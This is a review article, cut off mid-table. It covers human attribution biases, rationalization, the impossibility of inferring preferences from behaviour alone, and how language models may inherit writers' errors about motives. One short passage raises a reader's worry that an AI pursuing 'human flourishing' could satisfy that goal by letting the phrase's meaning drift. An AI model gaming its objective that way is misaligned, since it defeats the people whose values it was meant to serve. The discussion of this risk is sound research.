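# Human attribution biases and rationalizations inherited by text-trained models

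## What are attribution biases, and why do they matter for inferring what people want?

An attribution is an explanation of why someone acted or why an outcome occurred. Suppose a colleague walks into a meeting half an hour late. The others might decide that he is disorganised or arrogant. This is a dispositional attribution, which explains an act by the person's lasting traits. They might also suppose that his train broke down. This is a situational attribution, which explains an act by the person's circumstances. Most acts have causes of both sorts, and the people at the meeting usually have no way to check their explanation.

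An attribution bias is a systematic tendency to favour some explanations of behaviour over others, beyond what the evidence supports. Social psychologists have studied these biases since the mid-twentieth century. They matter for AI because language models learn about people mostly from what people write, including their explanations of each other's behaviour, and some researchers hope to use these models to infer what people value. For example, a model that has learned to explain lateness the way annoyed co-workers do may infer that a man who is late because his train was delayed does not care about the meeting.

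### The main biases

Correspondence bias is the tendency to infer a matching trait or attitude from behaviour that circumstances largely explain. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) contrasts it with what attribution theorists call the discounting principle, under which behaviour is no evidence about the person if the situation was enough to produce it. For example, a basketball player who misses free throws in a badly lit gym need not be a poor shot. People accept this rule in the abstract but break it in practice. In a classic experiment, readers thought a writer held opinions that a debate coach had ordered the writer to defend. Many textbooks call this bias the "fundamental attribution error", though some psychologists distinguish the two. Most researchers regard it as a mistake, but *Reconsidering the 'bias' in 'the correspondence bias'* disputes that.

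A related idea, the actor-observer asymmetry, holds that people explain their own acts by circumstances and other people's by character. The late colleague, for example, knows about the train and would blame it. A 2006 meta-analysis found surprisingly little support for this idea.

Naive realism is the belief that one sees the world as it is, and that people who disagree must therefore be ignorant, irrational or biased. The psychologist Lee Ross named it, and according to Nautilus' *Are You a Naive Realist*, he and his colleagues showed that this illusion of objectivity contributes to the tendency to blame people's character.

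In conflicts between groups, the bias concerns motives rather than traits. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) called the belief that one's own side acts from love of its members and the other side from hatred "motive-attribution asymmetry". They use "bias" to mean a tendency in how people respond, so the term does not imply that any particular judgement is false.

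People also misreport their own reasons for acting. A rationalization is a reason someone gives for an act afterward that didn't actually cause it. Cushman (2019), in *Rationalization is rational*, writes that a person performs an action and then "concocts the beliefs and desires that would have made it rational". The colleague who arrived late may come to sincerely believe that he skipped the first half hour because nothing useful ever happens in it.

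All of these are faults within folk psychology, the everyday theory people use to explain actions in terms of beliefs, desires and traits. Over-inference, a term that concerns AI assistants in particular, means ascribing attributes to a user that the available evidence does not support.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

One way to try to avoid this problem is to ignore what people say about their motives and watch what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a record of behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. According to *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, people in the early to mid 2010s expected to use this technique, among others, to make AI systems pursue human goals.

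Inferring what people want from what they do requires an assumption about how wants produce actions. The simplest is that people always choose what is best for them. A popular, looser version, called Boltzmann rationality, is that people choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they make mistakes at random and make worse mistakes less often. But human mistakes are not random. If the colleague misjudges the journey every Monday and arrives late fifty times, random error is a poor explanation, and anyone using this model will start to infer that he likes being late.

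Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (published at NeurIPS 2018) that no method can learn both a person's wants and their biases from behaviour alone. In their set-up, a policy, π, is a complete rule for what the person does in every situation. A planner, p, turns wants, represented by a reward function R, into a policy, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all of the person's good sense and biases. The observer sees only π and has to split it into a planner and a reward function. To make this task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π perfectly, so further observation cannot help.

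Any reward function whatever will fit, because there is always a planner that puts out π no matter what reward goes in. Three of the possible splits are extreme enough to show the difficulty. Applied to the late colleague, they look like this:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about him |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he in fact does, 0 for anything else | He is perfectly rational and wanted to be exactly as late as he was |
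| Anti-greedy: always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he in fact does, 0 for anything else | He is perfectly irrational and got the opposite of what he wanted at every step |
| Indifferent: produces the same conduct for any reward | 0 everywhere | He wants nothing at all |

Most people would prefer another reading, that he wants to be punctual but underestimates how long the journey takes. It predicts the same behaviour as the three readings in the table, so watching him could not give us a reason to favour it over them.

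Researchers already knew that behaviour doesn't fully determine rewards, but the ambiguities they had identified were milder. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change what a person prefers. Other ambiguities can be resolved by watching a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains however many environments the observer sees, and it matters for anyone who wants to help. An assistant would help the colleague to be late if it accepted the first row of the table, but would try to stop him if it accepted the second.

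The possible damage has a lower bound, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. Define the regret of a policy as the total reward that the best policy would have earned, minus what this one earns. Then whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

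Behaviour has not ruled that reward function out, since behaviour rules none out.

Later work still needs an assumption. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) takes as given that the inference requires a model of how rewards produce behaviour, and that even with one, a whole set of reward functions fits equally well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes the problem as ill-posed. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the true relation between human preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of the commonly used models, so these models may lead to unsound inferences from real data.

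### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often face this kind of problem. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, for example, and scientists usually use Occam's razor to choose the simplest. Surprisingly, Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor fails here. They measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

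Take any planner and reward function that fit the person's behaviour. Running the one on the other gives the policy, and the instruction to do so is very short, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But once a program has the policy, it needs only a line or two more to build any of the pairs in the table. "Do this whatever the reward" is one such line. For the indifferent planner, for instance, which they write as p_π, and for every fitting pair (p, R),

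K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is a small constant. The absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest available.

The sensible explanation is more complex because it has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number (the last digits of a social security number) changes what people will pay for goods. A full account would have to state how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy alone doesn't determine these details, because people who see the same behavior disagree about which parts of it were rational, and the same person can change their mind. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is more complex, but they state this as a conjecture because a formal definition of a "reasonable" explanation would probably already solve the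 problem.

Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't distinguish a want from its opposite. If both the planner and the reward function are negated, the two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. For example, one explanation is that the colleague wants to be on time and misjudges the journey. Another of about the same length is that he wants to be late and fails at that in a mirrored way.

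The theorem has a loophole because the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the correct explanation of human behaviour has the code "0". The theorem therefore covers only "reasonable" languages, meaning those that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as flipping a sign or searching for a maximum. There is no settled definition of a reasonable language, but designing a language around the correct explanation would require already knowing it.

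Yet people constantly infer what others want, and they mostly agree. When a man is red in the face, shouting and throwing punches, hardly anyone thinks he means well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share more than a preference for simple explanations. They must also share normative assumptions, which are assumptions about how a person's values relate to their behaviour that the behaviour alone cannot establish. Armstrong and Mindermann considered using evolution as a substitute for these assumptions, since natural selection presumably gave humans decision procedures that worked tolerably well. They thought this would be extremely difficult in practice, and it also requires human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

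### Language models as a source of the missing assumptions

The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that the result had much practical force. When the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Russell argued, it would have been ridiculous to suppose that he was trying to lose and won by mistake. Armstrong agreed about that game but pointed out that people do occasionally win by mistake. Armstrong had sometimes tried to lose at chess to a young daughter, and sometimes won anyway because she missed the winning trick. The two games differ in their context, but an observer with no assumptions cannot use context, and would see both real dollars and Monopoly dollars only as coloured pieces of paper.

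In 2023 Armstrong proposed a way around the impossibility result. Human writing is full of normative assumptions, some stated and many implied, and a language model trained on that writing has absorbed them, so one can describe a person's behaviour to the model and ask what the person wants. Armstrong tried this with OpenAI's GPT-3. When he described Kasparov's match against Deep Blue, the model answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win, and cited the money and the prestige. When Armstrong changed the opponent to Kasparov's young daughter, the model answered that his intentions were hard to know for certain, but that he likely cared more about her enjoying chess than about winning.

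Both answers are sensible, but almost any reader would have given them, and Armstrong claimed only that the model had some judgement and that later models would have more. Another test was less clear-cut. When asked about someone who shouts insults at people, GPT-3 first answered that this did not sound like a wish to help. When Armstrong pressed the point, it answered that if the people had done something wrong, the insults might have been meant to make them aware of their mistake. That may be true of some people who shout insults, but it is also exactly the reason such a person would give afterwards.

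Armstrong cautioned that the method works only on text, so someone would have to make sure that words such as "human" and "flourishing" refer to the same things for the machine as for people. He added that nobody has a definition of those words that covers all future situations, so the machine would have to extend them to strange cases roughly as people would. Some readers thought capable models would manage both without much trouble. Others answered that a system with the goal of "human flourishing" can meet that goal more easily if the meaning of the phrase can drift.

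One reader repeated the prompts on two versions of the model and found that only the version OpenAI had trained further on human feedback gave sensible answers. The original version gave a variety of inventive but unhelpful replies. Training on human feedback is part of post-training, the stage after text prediction that turns a model into an assistant, often using human ratings. So at least some of the good judgement in the Kasparov answers may depend on the raters and OpenAI's instructions to them, as well as on human writing.

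The most important objection here came from a commenter, who argued that sentences of the form "she did this, therefore she must have wanted that" are rare in text and often inaccurate or incomplete, because goals are hard to put into words, whereas behaviour is much easier to describe. The commenter suggested using the model to predict choices from preferences (forward inference) rather than to work out preferences from choices (inverse inference). The model could make predictions for many candidate preferences, and one could then look for the preferences whose predictions match what the person did. Several may match, but observing more varied behaviour would narrow them down.

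This suggestion is reasonable, but the earlier result still applies, because a model's forward predictions amount to a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. If the model predicts that people will be more consistent or more spiteful than they are, that error will carry over into the preferences inferred from its predictions.

Either way, the values a model infers depend heavily on the assumptions about why people act that it has picked up from human writing. Armstrong's proposal requires these assumptions to be widely shared, and many of them are. It also requires them to be roughly correct, not just somewhat informative. "People's acts reflect their character" is a normative assumption, and so is "our opponents act out of hatred". Either would allow a model to infer values from behaviour, and readers who share the assumption would find the answer natural. If the model's assumptions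 are systematically wrong, how does that affect the values it infers?

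## Does writing record why people act?

Armstrong's proposal relies on human writing as a source of sound assumptions about why people act. Much of that writing consists of reasons people gave for their own conduct, and it can mislead in three ways. Writers may not know what caused their actions. The colleague who arrived late, for example, may sincerely blame the train without realising that he dawdled over breakfast. Writers may also know the cause but give a more respectable one, as the colleague would if he knew he had overslept and blamed the train anyway. Finally, they may leave out the true cause because it is too dull or too shameful to mention. The colleague might write a full account of the meeting without mentioning that he was late.

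### When the writer does not know

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked why they did something, they infer plausible causes from theories they have picked up from their culture or from experience. Their answers are sometimes right, but only because the theory happens to fit the case.

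In one of the experiments, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs. Nisbett and Wilson had picked eight pairs to steer later answers. Learning "ocean-moon", for instance, was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide", an American brand, when asked to name a detergent. All eight pairs worked, on average doubling the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. The experimenters then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never mentioned one as a reason. For Tide, they said that it was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

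When the experimenters asked outright about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. To check whether these students really knew, Nisbett and Wilson calculated a ratio for each expected answer:

awareness ratio = students who reported an influence ÷ students whom the pair influenced

They estimated the second number from how many more expected answers students gave after learning the pair. If people could detect the influence, the ratio should be near 100%. It ranged from 0 to 244%, which looks more like guessing.

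The students' own reasons may still have been partly right. With a baseline of 10%, about half of those who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway, and for them "my mother uses Tide" may be the full explanation. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that their cues may have been necessary but not sufficient, in which case the mother's use of Tide and the word pair both contributed.

In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who spoke with a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half saw him behave coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent, his looks and his mannerisms, which were essentially the same in both versions. They insisted that these features had made them dislike him, when their dislike of him had made them judge the features more harshly.

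Nisbett and Wilson also described some of the experiments to people who had not taken part and asked them what would influence the participants. The outsiders' guesses closely resembled the participants' explanations and were wrong in the same way, so the participants seem to have had no private information to draw on. The errors are also systematic. If many diarists explain their purchases by the same mistaken theory, reading more diaries will not correct it.

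These experiments reveal errors only in groups, since nobody can tell which students were wrong about Tide. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) complained that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, yet no research programme had continued its work. They had published a method for detecting errors in individuals a year earlier, in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

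Participants noticed 13% of the 354 switches at the time. Including switches they later said they had noticed raises the figure to at most 26%, and the rate was no higher when the two faces looked less alike. Some people gave reasons that could only fit the face they had not chosen. For example, one participant who had chosen a blonde woman praised the other woman's dark hair. Johansson and colleagues called this effect choice blindness. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch scored them all for emotion, detail and confidence. The scores did not differ between explanations that followed a switch and those that did not, which suggests that close reading may not reveal an invented reason.

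Later experiments extended the effect to other kinds of choice. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, switched jams and teas after shoppers had picked a favourite, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. They missed at least half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, reversed people's answers on a survey of moral opinions. They found that 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments before. Detection rates vary between studies. Participants caught 40% of the altered answers in an experiment reported in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, and 40.5% of altered ratings in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness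 to occur*.

### Doubts about the experiments

In their most famous case, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by at a market stall which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it. Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, replies that the question of which identical pair is best has no good answer, so it may be quite rational to give an implausible one and defend it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have been mistaken about what it should be expected to reveal in this case.

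*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) presents newer evidence against choice blindness. In two experiments with 64 people in total, the researchers switched pictures on a screen and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened on switched trials whether or not the participant said anything, and participants often failed to report switches that they had noticed. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people hesitate to speak up, perhaps because they suspect their own mistake or a computer fault. Some of the comparisons rest on few participants, and pupils may react to a switch that the person has not consciously noticed. If Grassi and colleagues are right, some participants calmly explained choices that they knew they had not made. Their stated reasons would then be no more reliable than Johansson and Hall thought, even though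 they knew their own minds better.

The best evidence that people can report their reasons comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, which differed in nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and Morris and colleagues estimated those weights separately from their choices. The correlation between a participant's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes. It averaged 0.57 in a study of real films, where participants had to watch the trailer of a film they chose.

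Morris and colleagues also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. This time, the outsiders described a participant's reasons less accurately than the participant did, even though they saw all of the participant's choices and earned money for accuracy. Some earlier studies may have underrated how well people know their own reasons because they assumed that everyone weighs every attribute, which only 40% of these participants did. For comparison, *Parental rights or parental wrongs* gives the usual correlation between the weights people report and those their choices reveal as 0.40 to 0.70.

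It seems that people can often report the considerations they weighed but tend to miss influences they never considered, which would reconcile the two bodies of evidence. Morris's participants had the attributes in front of them, answered soon afterwards, and had nothing to hide, whereas nobody choosing stockings considered where each pair lay on the table. Written reasons should therefore be more trustworthy for a house purchase than for a snap judgement about a stranger.

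### When the writer knows and gives a better reason

In *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive* (1940), the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that people state motives mostly when someone questions what they did, and that they choose from a "vocabulary of motive", the set of motives their group accepts for that kind of situation. In one of his examples, a medieval monk writes that he gave food to a poor but pretty woman for the glory of God. Modern readers suspect that he was attracted to her. Mills thought this suspicion comes from the readers' own vocabulary, in which sex is a common motive, so it does not show why the monk acted. He added that vocabularies also affect conduct, since people may drop a plan if they cannot think of an acceptable reason for it.

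In *Accounts* (1968), Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman divided the explanations people give when others object to their behaviour into excuses and justifications. People who make an excuse admit that the act was bad but deny full responsibility for it. Someone who is late might say "the train broke down", and others plead ignorance, bodily urges or somebody else's fault. People who offer a justification accept responsibility but deny that the act was bad. Someone who is late might say "the first half hour is always a waste of time", and others say that nobody got hurt, that the victim deserved it, or that loyalty required it.

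Excuses usually point to circumstances, so people in trouble have an incentive to write situational attributions about themselves. Their accusers have an incentive to blame their character instead. Some of the actor-observer asymmetry in written text could therefore come from self-defence, even if both sides privately agree about the causes.

It is hard to measure how often people claim better motives than they had, because there is no independent record of motives. There is sometimes a record of what people did. *What the Polls Don't Show* (Hadaway, Marler and Chaves, 1993) compared what Americans told pollsters about going to church with attendance counts. In one Ohio county, about 36% of Protestants said they had attended in the past week, while the counts implied about 20%. For Catholics, polls put attendance at about half, while counts from 18 dioceses put it at 28%.

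Some of these people may have been answering whether they saw themselves as churchgoers. But the audience also mattered. Presser and Stinson (1998) found that claims of weekly attendance fell by about a third when people filled in a form privately or listed their activities for the day, instead of answering an interviewer's question about church. If people exaggerate an act that others could check, they probably feel at least as free to claim a better motive than they had, since nobody can check it. This is an inference, because the church studies did not ask people why they went.

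### When nobody writes the cause down

Some causes of behaviour are missing from text altogether. People flip a light switch on entering a room out of habit, and no one writes that reason down. Cushman observes that psychologists have done almost no research on how ordinary people understand habit and instinct, and that demonstrations of automatic behaviour often surprise the public, while demonstrations of rational behaviour do not.

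A cause can also be both trivial and embarrassing. In experiments by Latané and Darley, described by Nisbett and Wilson, people who overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure were less likely to help when more people could hear it. Latané and Darley asked participants in every way they could think of whether the presence of others had influenced them, and the participants kept saying no. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may be reluctant to admit that something so trivial affected such a serious decision. A bystander writing about the event would presumably describe how bad the seizure sounded and leave out how many others were listening.

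Omissions are harder to correct than false reasons, because a reader can look for evidence against a stated reason but has no claim to check when a cause is left out. Many of the causes in these experiments are features of the situation, such as a crowd or an object's position on a table. How much writers leave out is unknown, but if they omit situational causes more often than plans and wishes, their accounts will make behaviour look more deliberate than it was.

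### Is a false reason merely noise?

Cushman argues that stated reasons can be useful even when they are false. Much behaviour comes from instincts, habits and social norms, which evolution, experience and culture have shaped to work fairly well. These processes do not involve reasons, but a person who rationalizes the resulting behaviour may adopt the invented beliefs and desires. Cushman calls the result a useful fiction because it is false as an account of the past but may improve later decisions.

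Suppose a woman recoils from a snake by instinct, knowing nothing about snakes. She could explain this by supposing that snakes bite. She could also suppose that they shoot crossbows, which would explain it equally well. Cushman suggests that people choose between such explanations roughly as Bayes' rule recommends:

P(beliefs, desires | action) ∝ P(action | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

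The left side is the probability of the beliefs and desires, given the action. The first term on the right measures how well they would explain the action, and the second measures how plausible they were beforehand. The second term rules out the explanation involving crossbows, which was implausible to begin with. As Cushman points out, this is the same sort of inference as inverse reinforcement learning, except that the woman applies it to herself. She also assumes that her action was rational, although it was a reflex.

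Another of Cushman's examples is a taboo in Fiji against eating certain seafood during pregnancy. A woman who follows it only because others do might explain her behaviour by deciding that the seafood is dangerous. Most of it is in fact toxic, and her new belief would also give her a reason not to feed it to her baby.

The journal published the article with commentaries, many of them critical. Dahl and Waltzer re-examined the Fiji study and found that most of the mothers already believed the seafood was risky, so they were not blindly following a norm. They argue that rationalization is rare and occurs mainly when people choose between nearly equal options. Stafford calculated how far people's attitudes shift in the experiments behind the theory. In one experiment that Cushman features, participants wrongly believed they had chosen a holiday destination, and their ratings shifted by about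 0.07 points on a six-point scale. Two classic studies from the 1950s found shifts of about 11% and 13% of the scale. Cushman agrees that the effects are small but replies that these experiments use arbitrary choices, from which a sensible person would learn little.

Others accept that rationalization is common but doubt that it improves anyone's thinking. Ellis and Schwitzgebel describe Dana, whose newsagent gives her $20 in change instead of $1. She keeps the money, telling herself that he once sold her a damp newspaper. If a friend refuted this reason, she would find another, because she wants the money. Quilty-Dunn thinks that rationalization mainly protects self-esteem, and cites a study in which people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to believe that cows have emotions than people who had eaten cashews. Weinberg and Weinberg add that even if rationalization once worked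 well, it may fail for modern decisions such as saving for retirement, where feedback is poor and comes too late.

Altay and Mercier propose instead that people rationalize to protect their reputations. They cite an experiment in which having to give reasons made participants in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and participants in the United States less likely, in line with what each culture approves of. On their view, stated reasons still affect later behavior, because people who give a reason in public commit themselves to it and lose standing if they break that commitment.

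In reply, Cushman separated self-serving rationalization, which makes people look good, from "self-benefitting" rationalization, which improves their reasoning. He conceded that the key question is whether the second kind happens. There is better evidence that invented reasons can have lasting effects. Pärnamets, Johansson and Hall report that people who accept a switched choice and justify it often lean towards the switched option later, though some go back to their original choice.

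So false reasons don't average out like random noise, because they follow what a culture finds plausible and acceptable. They may also help predict what a person will do next, even if they are wrong about what the person did before. Dana's excuse about the newspaper is a poor guide to both, but its wording is no different from that of a reason she would stand by. How much weight such reasons deserve when inferring someone's values is a separate problem.

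### Which kinds of text distort motives most?

No study seems to have compared kinds of writing by how accurately they state motives, so the ranking in the table below, from least to most distorted, is entirely an inference. It assumes that distortion grows with the time since the act and with the writer's stake in readers' approval, and shrinks when someone can challenge the account. The church studies support the assumption about readers' approval, and Morris's results suggest that reports made soon after the act can be accurate.

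| Kind of text | What limits distortion | What adds to it |
|---|---|---|
| Diary | Short delay, usually no other reader | Unnoticed causes, and habits too dull to record |
| Court record | Opponents challenge each account and bring other evidence | Excuses and justifications can affect the verdict or sentence |
| Forum post | Often recent and anonymous, so shameful causes may appear | The writer wants sympathy and tells one side |
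| News report | Reporters can compare several sources | Guesses about other people's motives, official statements, a preference for unusual acts |
| Memoir | Private knowledge, sometimes old letters or diaries | Long delay, and a reputation to protect |
| Fiction | No reputation at stake for the characters | Invented motives, which have to make sense to readers |

Several of these placements are debatable. A defendant's testimony alone would rank near the bottom, and the court record ranks higher only because it also contains the other side's reply. A politician's diary, written with publication in mind, is closer to a memoir. Fiction is the hardest to place, because there is no real act for the author to be wrong about. It ranks last as a record of why real people act, but a novelist can give a character the petty or shameful motives that a memoirist would leave out.

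## How do writers' errors about motives become a model's errors?

A language model first learns by predicting text. In this stage, called pretraining, it sees the start of a passage and gives every possible next word a probability. Training then adjusts the model to reduce its average loss, which for an opening such as "He was late because" is

L = −Σ q(w) log p(w)

Here q(w) is the share of passages in which the word w comes next, p(w) is the probability the model gives to w, and the sum runs over all words. The loss is lowest when p equals q, and it does not depend on why anyone was actually late. A model that learned perfectly would therefore give each explanation as often as writers do, whether or not they are right.

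### How a perfect learner gets the wrong answer

Suppose a company's employees arrive late 100 times, 60 times because of circumstances such as broken-down trains and 40 times because of carelessness. People write about only 15 of the 60 cases caused by circumstances, because a delayed train is dull. Carelessness annoys them, so they write about 30 of the 40 careless cases. In 5 of the 15 accounts of lateness caused by circumstances, the writer wrongly blames the latecomer's character.

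| | Circumstances | Carelessness | Share due to carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| The cases people write about | 15 | 30 | 67% |
| The causes they give | 10 | 35 | 78% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that most of the error can come from what people choose to write about, even if nearly every account is accurate. The effect of that choice follows a simple rule:

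odds of carelessness in text = odds in reality × (share of careless cases written about ÷ share of circumstantial cases written about)

In the example this is 40/60 × 0.75/0.25 = 2, or two careless cases for every circumstantial one. More text of the same kind doesn't help, because ten times as many late arrivals would produce 450 accounts, and 350 of them (still 78%) would blame carelessness.

Undoing the error would require knowing how often each kind of case goes unrecorded, which can't be learned from the accounts because nobody wrote about the other 55 arrivals. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* makes the related point that developers can reduce a social bias by balancing the training data, but cognitive biases pervade language, and correcting them requires deciding what the corrected version should look like.

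The direction of the error depends on who writes the accounts. If the latecomers wrote most of them, trains would probably get too much of the blame. A model's training text also includes other evidence about lateness, such as a railway's punctuality figures, which a capable model might combine with the accounts.

### Reporting bias

In 2013, Gordon and Van Durme described reporting bias, the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In one of their examples, which *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats, plane crashes appear in news text far more often than motorcycle crashes, even though motorcycle crashes may be more common. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) attributes the bias to people usually leaving obvious facts unsaid, a rule of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice identified. As a result, according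 to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), text underrepresents likely events and overrepresents unlikely ones.

Earlier studies had found that small models amplify reporting bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large ones can overcome certain kinds of this bias, even when trained only on text.

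*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) found that scale does little to help models that match images with captions learn what captions leave out. People who caption a photograph rarely say what is to the left of what, how many objects there are, what is absent, or what happened before. In one huge collection of web captions, only about 0.1% described a spatial relation. The paper compared 32 versions of one model that differed in size and amount of training. Larger models and more training did not improve results on spatial relations or on before and after. They improved results on counting and absence, but so slowly that matching people would take an impractical amount of computing.

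Asking for the missing information worked better. When Kamath and colleagues had people caption 100 photographs under ordinary instructions, 2% of the captions noted that something was absent and 2% mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions requested these details, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. Instructions that asked only for counts and positions did little to increase mentions of before and after, so whoever collects the data has to know what is missing. Captions written by GPT-4 had similar gaps, which suggests that training on model-written text can pass reporting bias on to later models. Some commercial models from 2024 scored close to people on spatial relations, but their developers keep the training data secret, so outsiders can't tell why.

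Motives seem closer to the captions than to the colours, although no experiment here tested them. A model has a good chance of learning that bananas are yellow, despite all the mentions of green ones, because many texts state or imply it. Few texts state what share of late arrivals are due to carelessness. Asking people directly about their circumstances might supply some of the missing information, but only about influences that they noticed.

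### Knowing about a bias, imitating it and having it

Human writing also contains corrections to these errors. Psychology textbooks describe correspondence bias and warn against it. A novel may show a character who seems cold to the neighbours and then reveal that she is grieving. People also tell their own side of the story, such as that they were late because their train broke down. A model trained on this writing will learn both the errors and the corrections, and which of them appears in its answer may depend on the question.

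Experiments on bias in models often mix up three different things, which questions about the late colleague can separate:

- A model knows about a bias if it can define it or spot it in someone else. It might point out that the people in the meeting have ignored the train.
- A model imitates a bias if it gives a biased answer when asked to speak for a biased person. If the question is what an irritated manager would say about the colleague, "he's disorganised" may be the most accurate answer.
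- A model has a bias if its own judgement is skewed. Asked why the colleague was late, and told about the train, it still answers that he is disorganised.

Having the bias is clearly a fault, but imitating it is useful for predicting what people will do, and the proposal to infer preferences from a model's forward predictions depends on such imitation. Many experiments give a model a questionnaire written for human participants, so a biased answer could be either the model's own judgement or its guess at what a typical participant would say. For a model that has only been pretrained, this difference may hardly exist, since everything it writes continues some imagined author's text. The difference becomes clearer after post-training, when the model answers as an assistant.

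A model that can define a bias may still fail to recognise it in practice. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts. Eleven were psychological biases, including correspondence bias and naive cynicism, the assumption that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. The models defined the 32 concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and had psychologists judge whether each writer showed particular biases.

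When the models had defined a bias correctly, they still agreed with the psychologists on only about 59% to 69% of the posts, where guessing would give 50%. They were much better at inventing examples of biases, and the psychologists accepted at least 73% of each model's examples. Real posts are messier than textbook examples, and some may have been hard for the psychologists too. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are also old. Still, a model that can define correspondence bias may miss it in a real complaint about someone.

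*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on eight cognitive biases and found that every model showed bias in its answers, at average rates from 17.8% to 57.3%. The bias tended to be lower in larger models and with more detailed prompts.

### Does the bias come from pretraining or post-training?

Post-training could correct errors learned from text if the people rating answers reward careful ones, but it could also add errors because raters have their own biases. Only the version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback answered Armstrong's Kasparov questions sensibly, but that doesn't show that post-training taught it anything about motives. The original "davinci" model may have absorbed the same assumptions and failed to treat the prompt as a question.

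Other comparisons have mixed results. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that some intuitive biases of the early GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. But in *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) found that three biases were stronger in models after instruction tuning, a form of post-training on examples of instructions and good responses. One was belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable.

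To separate the two sources, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025) trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on their own instruction data and on each other's. They repeated each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. They then measured 32 biases with pairs of questions that differed only in a biasing element. For anchoring, they asked what share of a resource to allocate, with or without first asking whether it should be more than 74%. Each bias received a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic effect.

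A model's 32 scores can be treated as a point in space, so that models with similar biases lie close together. If the biases came mainly from the instruction data, models that shared those data should be neighbours. In fact, models with the same pretraining were closer:

| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.18 | 1.33 |
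| Instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 |

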